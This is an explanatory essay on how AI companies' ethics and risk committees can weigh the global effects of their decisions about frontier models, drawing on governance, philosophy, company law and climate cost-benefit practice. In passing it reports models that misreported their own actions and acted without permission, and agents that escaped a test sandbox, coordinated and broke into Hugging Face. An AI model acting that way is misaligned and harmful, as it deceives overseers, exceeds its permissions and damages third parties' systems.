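# How AI company ethics and risk committees can account for the global effects of their decisions

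## The committees that decide on frontier models, and how far their decisions reach

An artificial intelligence (AI) ethics or risk committee advises on or decides what a company does with its AI models, based on ethics or risk. Some of these groups are part of a company's board of directors, some are made up of employees, and one is an outside trust that elects most of a company's board. Below, "committee" refers to all of them.

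The committees' most important decisions concern *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all build them. People in most countries use these models, which can also affect people who have never heard of them. The committees have few members, and most of those whose names are public work in the United States. How a committee can account for everyone else depends first on what it has the power to do.

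### What an ethics committee is for

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". The definition is loose, so a company still has to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions (and whether they bind the company), and what resources it gets.

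"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" lists six possible responsibilities, and one board can have several of them. It can advise the directors, for instance against a military partnership or a new investor who cares mainly about profit. It can oversee the release of models and the publication of research. It can help assess particular risks, for example by pointing out a hazard that staff have missed or by hiring outside testers. It can check whether the company's risk management works. It can interpret the company's ethical principles in a concrete case. Finally, it can hear concerns from staff, such as an engineer who has found a serious flaw that a manager wants to ignore.

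An ethics board can be part of the company or a separate entity, such as a nonprofit, bound to the company by contract. Separation gives the board some independence from management, but it does not determine whether the company must follow the board's advice. Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board usually cannot force the board of directors to do anything, so its advice works best on directors who already take risk seriously. Part-time members may lack the time to review a company's practices properly, and most will lack the specialised skill. An ethics board can even make things worse if the company's own testers start to assume that someone else will catch their mistakes.

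The early record was not encouraging. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, amid protests over its membership.

### OpenAI

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, oversees how safely the company develops and deploys models, and it can require changes, including halting a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. They also secured a requirement that the company's directors consider only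 OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information before its final review also delayed models. Kolter reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The testimony is still unusually good evidence that a committee has affected the release date of a frontier model, though it does not show whose safety the members were considering.

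The same group has doubts about the committee's capacity. All its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. At the time of the group's September 2026 report, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit is supposed to oversee. OpenAI also has not published what counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

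Later that month, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee, Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The day after joining, he said that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

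The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body below the board. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on when a model is safe to release, makes this group responsible for judging which threats to plan for, whether safeguards are sufficient, and whether a model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability at which the policy requires extra safeguards or a halt. For example, if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help, a rule might forbid selling it until certain protections were in place.

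In practice, crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a model's development. The framework calls for OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches the "critical" level in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. In August 2026, with its Astra model approaching that level in cyber operations, OpenAI paused some training. By September, Not For Private Gain reported, it had classed Astra as critical and restarted its largest training run, without having updated the framework to state what safeguards a critical model needs. It then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Once the model crossed the threshold, people had to decide what to do partly without written rules, and the make-up of a committee matters for such decisions.

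In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision to the press, and Altman called it part of the normal course of business. It is unclear whether either committee was involved.

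Since then OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it reaches customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them, which is weaker than a promise that they will. Less is known about a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their open letter to all three bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety at the company.

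### Anthropic

Anthropic's check is more indirect. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors, and the directors oversee the managers who build and sell the models.

Anthropic's reason for this design, which it announced in 2023, was *externalities*, the costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to a decision or transaction. Factory smoke is the usual example, because most of the people who breathe it neither own the factory nor buy from it. Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge it for harm. Ordinary company law gives the public little help, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, from economic disruption to threats to humanity to large gains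 in health, and it wanted some directors to answer to someone other than investors. The argument is especially strong for people abroad, who usually cannot vote for the government that regulates the company either.

The trust holds a special class of stock that has no monetary value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic says the trustees own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time and service. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company, and advise the board and management on critical decisions. They have received the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. They must get advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would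 have to go through the directors.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Ben Bernanke is an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. All four work at American institutions, and none is an AI researcher by profession. The first group of trustees included one AI researcher, Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become an Anthropic executive.

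The trust's best-documented use of its power is appointing directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now held a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's post analysing the company's charter, reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the trust had not filled the seat by early October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, written shortly before the company sold shares to the public in November, lists six directors, three from the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. According to loops, the charter gives the chief executive the tie-breaking vote. With one seat unfilled, the trust therefore had only half the sitting board and no tie-breaking vote, although it was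 entitled to a majority.

The share offering made Anthropic's seven co-founders another centre of power. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public sale of shares, they together have 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust still chooses most of the directors, but its design has always let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and judges that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The list of trustees gives some support to that description. Before the filing, it was hard to check how easily anyone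 could overrule the trustees because, as loops complained, the trust agreement was not public.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Liddell is a New Zealand-born executive who worked in the Trump White House. Narasimhan, an American physician, runs the Swiss drug company Novartis. He earlier worked on malaria, tuberculosis and child poverty in Gambia, Peru and India, and spent a year at the World Health Organization. The public biographies of Anthropic's overseers show little experience of poorer countries beyond this and Shah's work at the health charity.

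### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and China

The other large developers had quite different committees when Schuett and colleagues surveyed them in 2023. Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversaw the company's human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. By February 2025, under the company's published safety framework, other internal bodies were to review its plans for models that come near a dangerous capability. These included a safety council for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Microsoft's committee, Aether, advised the company's leaders on the challenges and opportunities of AI.

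Meta's Oversight Board, whose members come from many countries, makes binding decisions, which few ethics boards do. But it rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and has no say over whether a frontier model is released.

Since December 2023, China's trial measures on the ethical review of science and technology have required companies whose AI research touches ethically sensitive matters to set up a review committee of at least seven people, some from outside the company. The committee can approve a project, send it back for changes or reject it. Some work, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, also needs a second review by outside experts. That category reflects a concern about domestic order, and a committee could comply fully with the rule while giving little thought to users abroad.

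### What there is to decide

A committee may have to decide whether to train a model at all, or whether to continue training after something has gone wrong. Once the model exists, the company can release it to everyone, limit access to it or withhold it. It can limit access in many ways. The company can keep the model on its own computers and let customers use it only online, so that the company can check who they are and cut them off. It can release a smaller version and watch for misuse before releasing the larger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. It can also give access only to chosen customers.

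Committees also decide whether to publish a research result, a dangerous finding or an account of an accident. Publishing can help others protect themselves, but it can also show an attacker what to do.

Some of these decisions are easier to reverse than others. A company can shut down an online service within hours, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or a method that has been published. It can usually release a withheld model later, although people who needed it in the meantime will have gone without.

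### Four routes across a border

A decision made in San Francisco can affect someone in another country through *ordinary use*, in which nobody breaks a rule and the model works as intended. Suppose a bank in London starts using a frontier model to answer customers' questions and ends its contract with a call centre in Manila. The bank and the AI company agreed to the deal, and both gain. The workers in Manila bear a cost they never agreed to, which makes it an externality in the sense Anthropic had in mind. Ordinary use can also benefit people abroad. A patient may recover thanks to a drug that a laboratory on another continent found with a model's help.

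*Misuse by third parties* needs only one person with access and bad intentions, and the victim can be anywhere. Schuett and colleagues mention that someone could use AI built for drug discovery to design biochemical weapons. A criminal in one country can use a model to break into a hospital's computers in another, even if the company doesn't sell its product there. A committee that considers only the company's markets will therefore miss some of the people at risk.

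*Accidents* can affect other countries before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents (models acting on their own to carry out tasks) had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own models were responsible. Holding back a product would not have prevented this, because the danger came from training and testing, the stages outsiders see least. The worst accident that anyone on these committees describes would be global. Christiano wrote that if developers build superintelligence without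 better methods of control, people will permanently lose control of it, and most people could die.

The remaining route is *being denied a model or its protection*. When a company withholds a model or limits it to chosen customers, the people left out lose the help it could have given them. For example, a company might give a model that is very good at finding software flaws to a few dozen large firms first, so that they can repair their systems. A water utility that runs some of the same software, in a country with no firm on the list, would have to wait for a repair, and meanwhile somebody could find the same flaw by other means. This harm is easy to leave out of an assessment because nobody has done anything to the utility.

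Most thinking about committees has focused on the middle two of these. Schuett and colleagues treat accidents and misuse as the main sources of harm, and prioritize threats to life and physical safety over financial loss. That order is defensible for a committee with few members and little time. But a committee built to their plan could do its job well and never discuss the call centre in Manila or the water utility.

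Reducing harm through one of these routes can also increase it through another. Checking customers' identities and admitting only a chosen few makes misuse less likely but leaves more people without access. A wide release gives more people access but makes misuse more likely, and it speeds up whatever effects ordinary use has on jobs and prices abroad. A committee that asks only whether a model is safe to release leaves out the effects of restricting it.

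## Whose interests count

Once a committee has listed the effects of a decision, it has to choose whose gains and losses to count. Economists say that people whose gains and losses are counted have *standing*. The term comes from cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to compare the costs and benefits of a dam or a regulation. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts gave too little thought to whose benefits they were counting. Their hard cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals.

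### Being counted, having a say and having a claim

Whittington and MacRae list several ways to give people standing: they can take part in the decision, analysts can count their preferences (or their welfare, if they cannot express preferences), or someone they did not choose can speak for them. Only taking part gives them a say. A baby has no vote on a vaccination programme, for example, but any sensible analysis counts the baby's health. Below, standing means only being counted. The *all-affected principle* goes further. It is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to a say in it.

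Having standing also differs from having a legal claim. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to a chatbot in London probably cannot sue the company that built the model, but the company's committee can still count her loss. Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, argued instead that standing is no different from rights, and that cost-benefit analysis rests on legal analysis. This view handles criminals' losses well. If a company restricts a model that is good at breaking into computers, a ransomware gang loses income, and the committee can ignore that loss because the gang had no right to the money. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, had used the value assumptions behind cost-benefit analysis itself to decide who has standing.

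The legal approach is harder to apply to foreigners, because the rights that a country's courts will enforce depend largely on where people live and where the harm happens. If a committee followed only the law, whether it counted someone's losses would depend on jurisdiction. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, still lists among the key issues whether foreigners count.

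Cost-benefit analysis usually leaves out the interests of people in other countries. According to Dobes, in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis*, the orthodox view gives standing to the whole of a country's society, or at least to its citizens, apparently because they pay for the project through their taxes. That reasoning makes some sense for a road but little for a frontier model, which investors and customers in many countries pay for. It also explains only why people who don't pay shouldn't share in the benefits, not why harm to them should be ignored, such as the harm to a patient abroad whose hospital loses its records to hackers.

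Companies usually start with an even narrower set of interests. *Standing and Perspective in CBA*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the social view of a project with a firm's investor view, which amounts to a financial appraisal. In a financial appraisal of a model release, the hospital matters only if the company might lose sales or a lawsuit over it.

### The argument for equal standing

The argument for requiring the committee to count everyone's interests equally is that people's interests matter equally wherever they live, and that the decision foreseeably affects people everywhere.

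Peter Singer wrote the best-known defence of the first premise, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy, and that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is nearby or thousands of miles away. Simon Caney reaches much the same conclusion in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) by looking at the reasons people give for the rights of their fellow citizens. If citizens have rights because they are persons with lives of their own to lead, then foreigners have them too, because they are also persons and nobody earns their place of birth.

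Thomas Pogge's "Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty" (1992) divides cosmopolitanism into three claims: individuals, rather than nations or families, are what ultimately matter; every living person matters equally; and every person matters to everyone, not only to compatriots. The third claim is the most relevant here. An executive who thinks that people in Malawi matter, but that their own government should look after them, accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

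Few philosophers deny that people have equal worth. David Miller, a leading defender of special duties to compatriots, accepts this but denies that it settles how each of us should act. Parents should do more for their own child than for the child next door, even though the two children have equal worth. Nationality may be a matter of luck, but family is too, so luck alone does not rule out special duties to compatriots.

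The second premise is a factual claim, and "everywhere" overstates it. Delaying a shopping feature in Canada has very little effect in Chad. But releasing a frontier model can affect people in most countries through ordinary use and misuse, and withholding it can affect them too. The word "foreseeably" is harder to apply, because a committee can foresee that criminals will use a model to break into hospitals without knowing which hospitals. The people harmed still have standing, just as a government that raises the speed limit has to count the resulting deaths even though it doesn't know who will die.

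Singer conceded that we may be better at judging what people near us need, but thought that by the 1970s fast communication had removed most of this excuse for favoring them. Committee members in California probably still know more about the software in American hospitals than in Malawian ones. That gives them a reason to learn more about Malawian hospitals, because a patient's interest in working equipment doesn't depend on how much the committee knows about it.

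The conclusion also requires a third premise, that nothing in the committee members' role allows them to put some people first. Most of the serious disagreement is about this third premise.

### Special duties to compatriots, customers and shareholders

In *On Nationality* (1995), Miller describes a nation as a community whose members recognise obligations to one another. These obligations are part of what makes it a community, much as loyalty is part of friendship. If this is right, the obligations bind citizens, who carry them out mainly through their state. An AI company is not a nation's agent in this sense, and its staff, investors and customers have many nationalities. Anthropic's New Zealand-born director, Chris Liddell, for example, would not seem obliged to give New Zealanders' interests extra weight in the company's decisions.

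Thomas Nagel argues in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) that a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities its laws produce, because it forces those laws on them and claims to act in their name. He thinks people who share no state owe each other much less. They must respect basic rights, and relieve extreme need where they can do so without serious sacrifice. An AI company doesn't make laws for Americans or anyone else, so on Nagel's reasoning it owes Americans no more equality than it owes other people. His view lowers what the company owes to people in general and gives it no reason to prefer one nationality.

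Duties to customers are easier to defend because they come from promises, and they extend no further than those promises. A company that is paid by a bank, for example, owes the bank a working service and a prompt warning about faults.

Milton Friedman made the classic case for putting shareholders first in "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits" (1970). He argued that an executive works for the owners, and that one who spends their money on good causes is in effect taxing them without having been elected to do so. In his view, business should make money within the law and ordinary ethical custom, and government should deal with problems such as pollution.

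However, Friedman allowed an exception for corporations with a charitable purpose, such as hospitals, whose managers aim to provide a service. Anthropic and OpenAI fall somewhere between a hospital and an ordinary business, and their investors have had fair warning. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a statement in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests.

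The other weakness in Friedman's case matters more for people abroad. He relied on a government that both answers to the victims and controls the company. But the US government doesn't answer to the worker in Manila, and her own government has little power over a company in San Francisco that sells to a bank in London.

### Harming outsiders and favouring insiders

Special duties, where they exist, may not permit much. A mother may spend her savings on her own son's schooling rather than a stranger's, but she may not rob the stranger to pay the fees. Pogge argues in "The Bounds of Nationalism" (1998) that the same limit applies to nations. In his view, people may put compatriots first when they give help, but their duty not to harm foreigners unjustly is as strong as their duty not to harm each other. Miller comes close to this in "Reasonable Partiality towards Compatriots" (2005), where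 he allows no partiality in the duty not to violate basic rights. Nagel's minimum also includes that duty.

International law has a similar rule. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and ruled in 1941 that no state has the right to let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another. The smelter's value to Canadians did not entitle Canada to discount the losses of American farmers.

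If a company's model helps someone break into a foreign hospital, the company has contributed to a harm, and its ties to its investors don't justify giving the patients' interests less weight. The call-centre workers lose their jobs because a competitor offers something cheaper. Most people don't regard that as a wrong, but it is a real loss and belongs in the total. With the water utility that is waiting for a repair, the company may have done something closer to harming it than to withholding a benefit. If the company's model found the flaw, the company told forty large firms, and the news leaked, the utility is now in more danger than if the company had never looked.

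One defensible rule is that a committee may favour customers when giving benefits, such as early access or support, but must count expected harm in full wherever it occurs. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The rule uses this measure because any widely used model will help some criminal somewhere, which makes a flat ban on harming outsiders useless. Singer would think the rule too easy on the company, since in his view failing to save the child in the pond is itself a serious wrong. But he and Miller could both accept the part about harm, which makes it a good minimum for a committee whose members disagree about the rest.

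### What company law allows and requires

Directors can follow such a rule only if the law lets them. In a conventional Delaware corporation, such as Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, directors must serve the stockholders and may consider other people's interests only insofar as this benefits the stockholders. They still have plenty of room to do this, since courts rarely second-guess a business decision and a scandal abroad can hurt profits.

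In a public benefit corporation, by contrast, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the financial interests of stockholders, "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the public benefit named in the company's charter. That wording does not limit the people affected to Delaware or the United States. So directors of Anthropic and OpenAI may consider the interests of the worker in Manila for her own sake, and they must if the effect on her is material. The law does not specify how much weight to give her interests.

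*Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026), a Delaware ruling, concerned MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. MPower urgently needed cash, and two of its lenders offered a deal that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who approved it. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of a conventional one, have no overriding duty to get the best price when control changes hands. He dismissed the case because the law protects a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it.

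The ruling gives some support to a committee that wants to consider effects in other countries. Cook reasoned that stockholders who accuse directors of failing to inform themselves reasonably must address all three interests the directors have to balance. By the same logic, a board that never asks how its models affect people in other countries is not fully informed, though the judge left open how strict the test should be. The MPower stockholders complained only that the directors could have found a better deal, and did not allege that they had failed to learn about other people's interests, such as those of the students.

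Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects that person. Stockholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The call-centre workers could sue only if together they owned enough Anthropic stock to meet this threshold. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law requires it to send the report only to stockholders.

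When Anthropic announced its trust, it acknowledged that the corporate form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable to the public. The trust only partly fills this gap. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, explains that the trust serves a purpose rather than named beneficiaries. The only parties it lists as able to enforce the trust are the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

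### Missions that name humanity

CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* quotes the charters of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's stated benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of ...". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Both cover everyone, whatever their nationality, and Anthropic's "long term" seems to include people not yet born. Neither includes a way to weigh some people's interests against others'. A model that helped most people but ruined a few million might benefit "humanity" as a whole. It is harder to argue that it would benefit "all of humanity", though a company could not carry out a mission that let any one person who was harmed block a release.

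With so little guidance, the companies mostly interpret the words for themselves. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that experts say Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. She also doubted that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" would ask the right questions about it.

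OpenAI's directors have less leeway on safety and security. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows them to consider only the mission on these issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Read literally, this bars them from favoring customers, employees or Americans, who count only as members of humanity. It is about as close as company law has come to equal standing. OpenAI's charter also promises that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, the company would stop competing with it and help it instead. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to this promise.

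Whether stockholders' financial interests count depends on whether an issue concerns safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the attorneys general define these issues to include everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. A cyberattack on a hospital surely qualifies, but the closure of a call centre probably doesn't, so it would fall under the ordinary balance, which includes stockholders' financial interests.

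The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect this official. California's attorney general, who signed for "the People of the State of California", also obtained OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters there. People elsewhere are included in OpenAI's mission but have no official of their own to press their interests. Neither attorney general deserves blame for this gap, and both obtained real concessions on safety.

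Directors who take the mission seriously may also provoke investors into undoing their work. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper on this danger by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli seller. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the seller permanent rights in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

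Fried prefers Anthropic's design because the investors' power to end the trust should keep the trustees from going too far. Two failures are weak evidence for a general law, but a committee at Anthropic can give people abroad full standing only as long as investors accept the cost.

### The price of a ton of carbon

Climate policy in the United States is the clearest precedent, because officials changed whose losses they counted and published the resulting estimates. The *social cost of carbon* is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. The gas spreads through the atmosphere, so a ton emitted in Ohio does the same damage in Bangladesh as a ton emitted in Dhaka. Analysts estimate losses over the following centuries from causes such as heat, floods and poor harvests, and discount later losses. They can add up the losses of everyone in the world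 or only those within the United States.

The Obama administration estimated the climate damage from carbon dioxide emissions worldwide, while the first Trump administration estimated only the damage within the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared the two sets of estimates in 2020. At the same 3% discount rate, the global estimate for a ton emitted that year was about $50 and the domestic estimate was about $7.

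| Period | Whose losses counted | Damage from a ton emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, by 2016 | Everyone's | About $50 |
| Trump, first term | Those within the United States | About $7 |
| Biden, from 2021 | Everyone's | $51 |
| Biden's Environmental Protection Agency, from late 2023 | Everyone's | $190 |

The first two figures are in 2018 dollars and the others in 2020 dollars. The rise to $190 came from newer damage estimates and a lower discount rate, not from a change in standing. The first Trump administration also published a figure of about $1, which combined domestic standing with a 7% discount rate. The sevenfold gap between $50 and $7 is the fair measure of the effect of standing alone, though it is rough because damage abroad can later hurt Americans through trade, migration or war.

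A gap that wide can reverse a decision. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the Clean Power Plan, its rule on carbon dioxide from power stations, would cost $8.4 billion in 2030 and prevent $20 billion of climate damage. On climate alone, the rule was clearly worth having. If only a seventh of the damage falls within the United States, the benefit drops to about $2.9 billion, and the rule loses $5.5 billion. (The EPA also expected cleaner air to save American lives, and on its figures that benefit alone exceeded the cost.)

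An official could give foreigners partial standing by counting their losses at some fraction *w* of their full value. The Clean Power Plan's climate benefits equal its costs when 2.9 + 17.1*w* = 8.4, or *w* ≈ 0.32. Anyone who would count a dollar of damage abroad as at least 32 cents should therefore have approved the rule on climate grounds. This fraction depends on where people live, whereas an *equity weight* depends on how poor they are.

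### Foreigners in Circular A-4

The American government's general rule on whose interests count is in Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance on how agencies should analyse regulations. The 2003 version told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and to report any effects abroad separately. The main analysis would therefore count effects on a Mexican living in Texas but not on her sister in Mexico. While this version was in force, the Obama administration used the global cost of carbon, which includes damage in other countries. Makers of commercial refrigerators objected in court that an energy rule compared global benefits with national costs, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2016. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of a methane rule, partly because the agency had counted only domestic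 damage.

OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) loosened the rule. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that it kept a global perspective for some cases, and the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that it explained when agencies could consider effects worldwide. They could do so, for instance, when damage abroad was a useful proxy for damage to Americans, or when counting it might encourage other countries to do the same. Most of these are reasons of American self-interest. Even at its most generous, the government fell far short of Singer's premise, because it counted foreigners' interests much as a conventional corporation does, when this served the people it already counted.

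In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 one, which the Biden White House's *Regulatory Matters* page had listed as superseded and rescinded. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) describes one aim of regulatory review as limiting regulations, where the law allows, to those with net benefits "to the American people". Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that, when she wrote, the government had withdrawn the 2023 circular on regulation but not a similar one from the same year, Circular A-94.

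In February 2026 the EPA went further and repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its analysis of the repeal left out the cost of greenhouse gases, and so excluded climate losses to Americans as well as to everyone else. The agency argued that the effect on temperature was small compared with the uncertainty, and claimed gains of up to $1 trillion. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an analysis by the economics research group Resources for the Future, included climate costs and found that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles alone would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. The choice of whose losses to count explains only part of the difference, because the group also counted far more of the fuel savings that drivers would lose.

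### Running the numbers on a model

A committee can calculate a break-even fraction too. In an invented example, releasing a model would bring $300 million to the company's investors and customers, but cause expected harm of $100 million to other people in its home country and $400 million to other people abroad. The release has a net benefit of $200 million if the committee counts only investors, customers and people at home, but a net loss of $200 million if it counts everyone equally. The break-even fraction is one half, because benefits and harms are equal when harm abroad counts half as much as harm at home.

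The committee only has to agree on whether the right fraction is above or below one half. If the harm abroad were $10 billion, the break-even fraction would be 0.02, and almost any member who cared about foreigners at all would vote no. If the harm abroad were $150 million, even a strict follower of Singer would find the release worthwhile in total. Members would then not need to argue about whether foreigners count, but they would still have to argue about how to share the gains and losses.

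Counting the interests of people abroad doesn't always favour caution. Suppose that restricting a security model to a few dozen large firms would save people in the company's home country $50 million in expected misuse and cost them $20 million in lost use, a net gain of $30 million. If the restriction also left utilities and hospitals abroad $90 million worse off, after allowing for the misuse it prevented there, it would lose $60 million overall. A committee that counted everyone equally would then open access more widely.

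## Finding out what a model does in other countries

Real committees start without a figure, such as $400 million of harm abroad, that would make a release easy to judge, and they may not know which countries to ask about. The usual way to find out is *human rights due diligence*, a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and answers for harm to people's rights, wherever they live. It rarely produces a dollar figure, but a company that does it properly learns whom its product may hurt and which harms to deal with first.

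### Human rights due diligence, step by step

The method comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which apply to companies of every size in every country. They cover at least the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights, such as life, privacy, free expression and an adequate standard of living, and the main labour rights. They create no new legal duties, but under them a company should respect these rights even where the government does not.

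The company begins by identifying who might be harmed and how. It should do this before starting a new activity or launching a product, and periodically afterward, because a calm country can become unstable within a year. It should consult the people who may be affected, in a language they speak. If it cannot reach them, it can consult independent experts, such as local human rights defenders. The assessment must cover risks to people as well as risks to the company.

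A company that cannot deal with every harm at once then sets priorities by *severity*, which means how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a model sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines in Swahili and, far more often, misspells names in Portuguese. The Swahili fault comes first, even if it affects fewer people, because it could cause a death, which nobody can undo. This method only ranks harms against each other, so a company that wants numerical limits on harm needs a more precise one.

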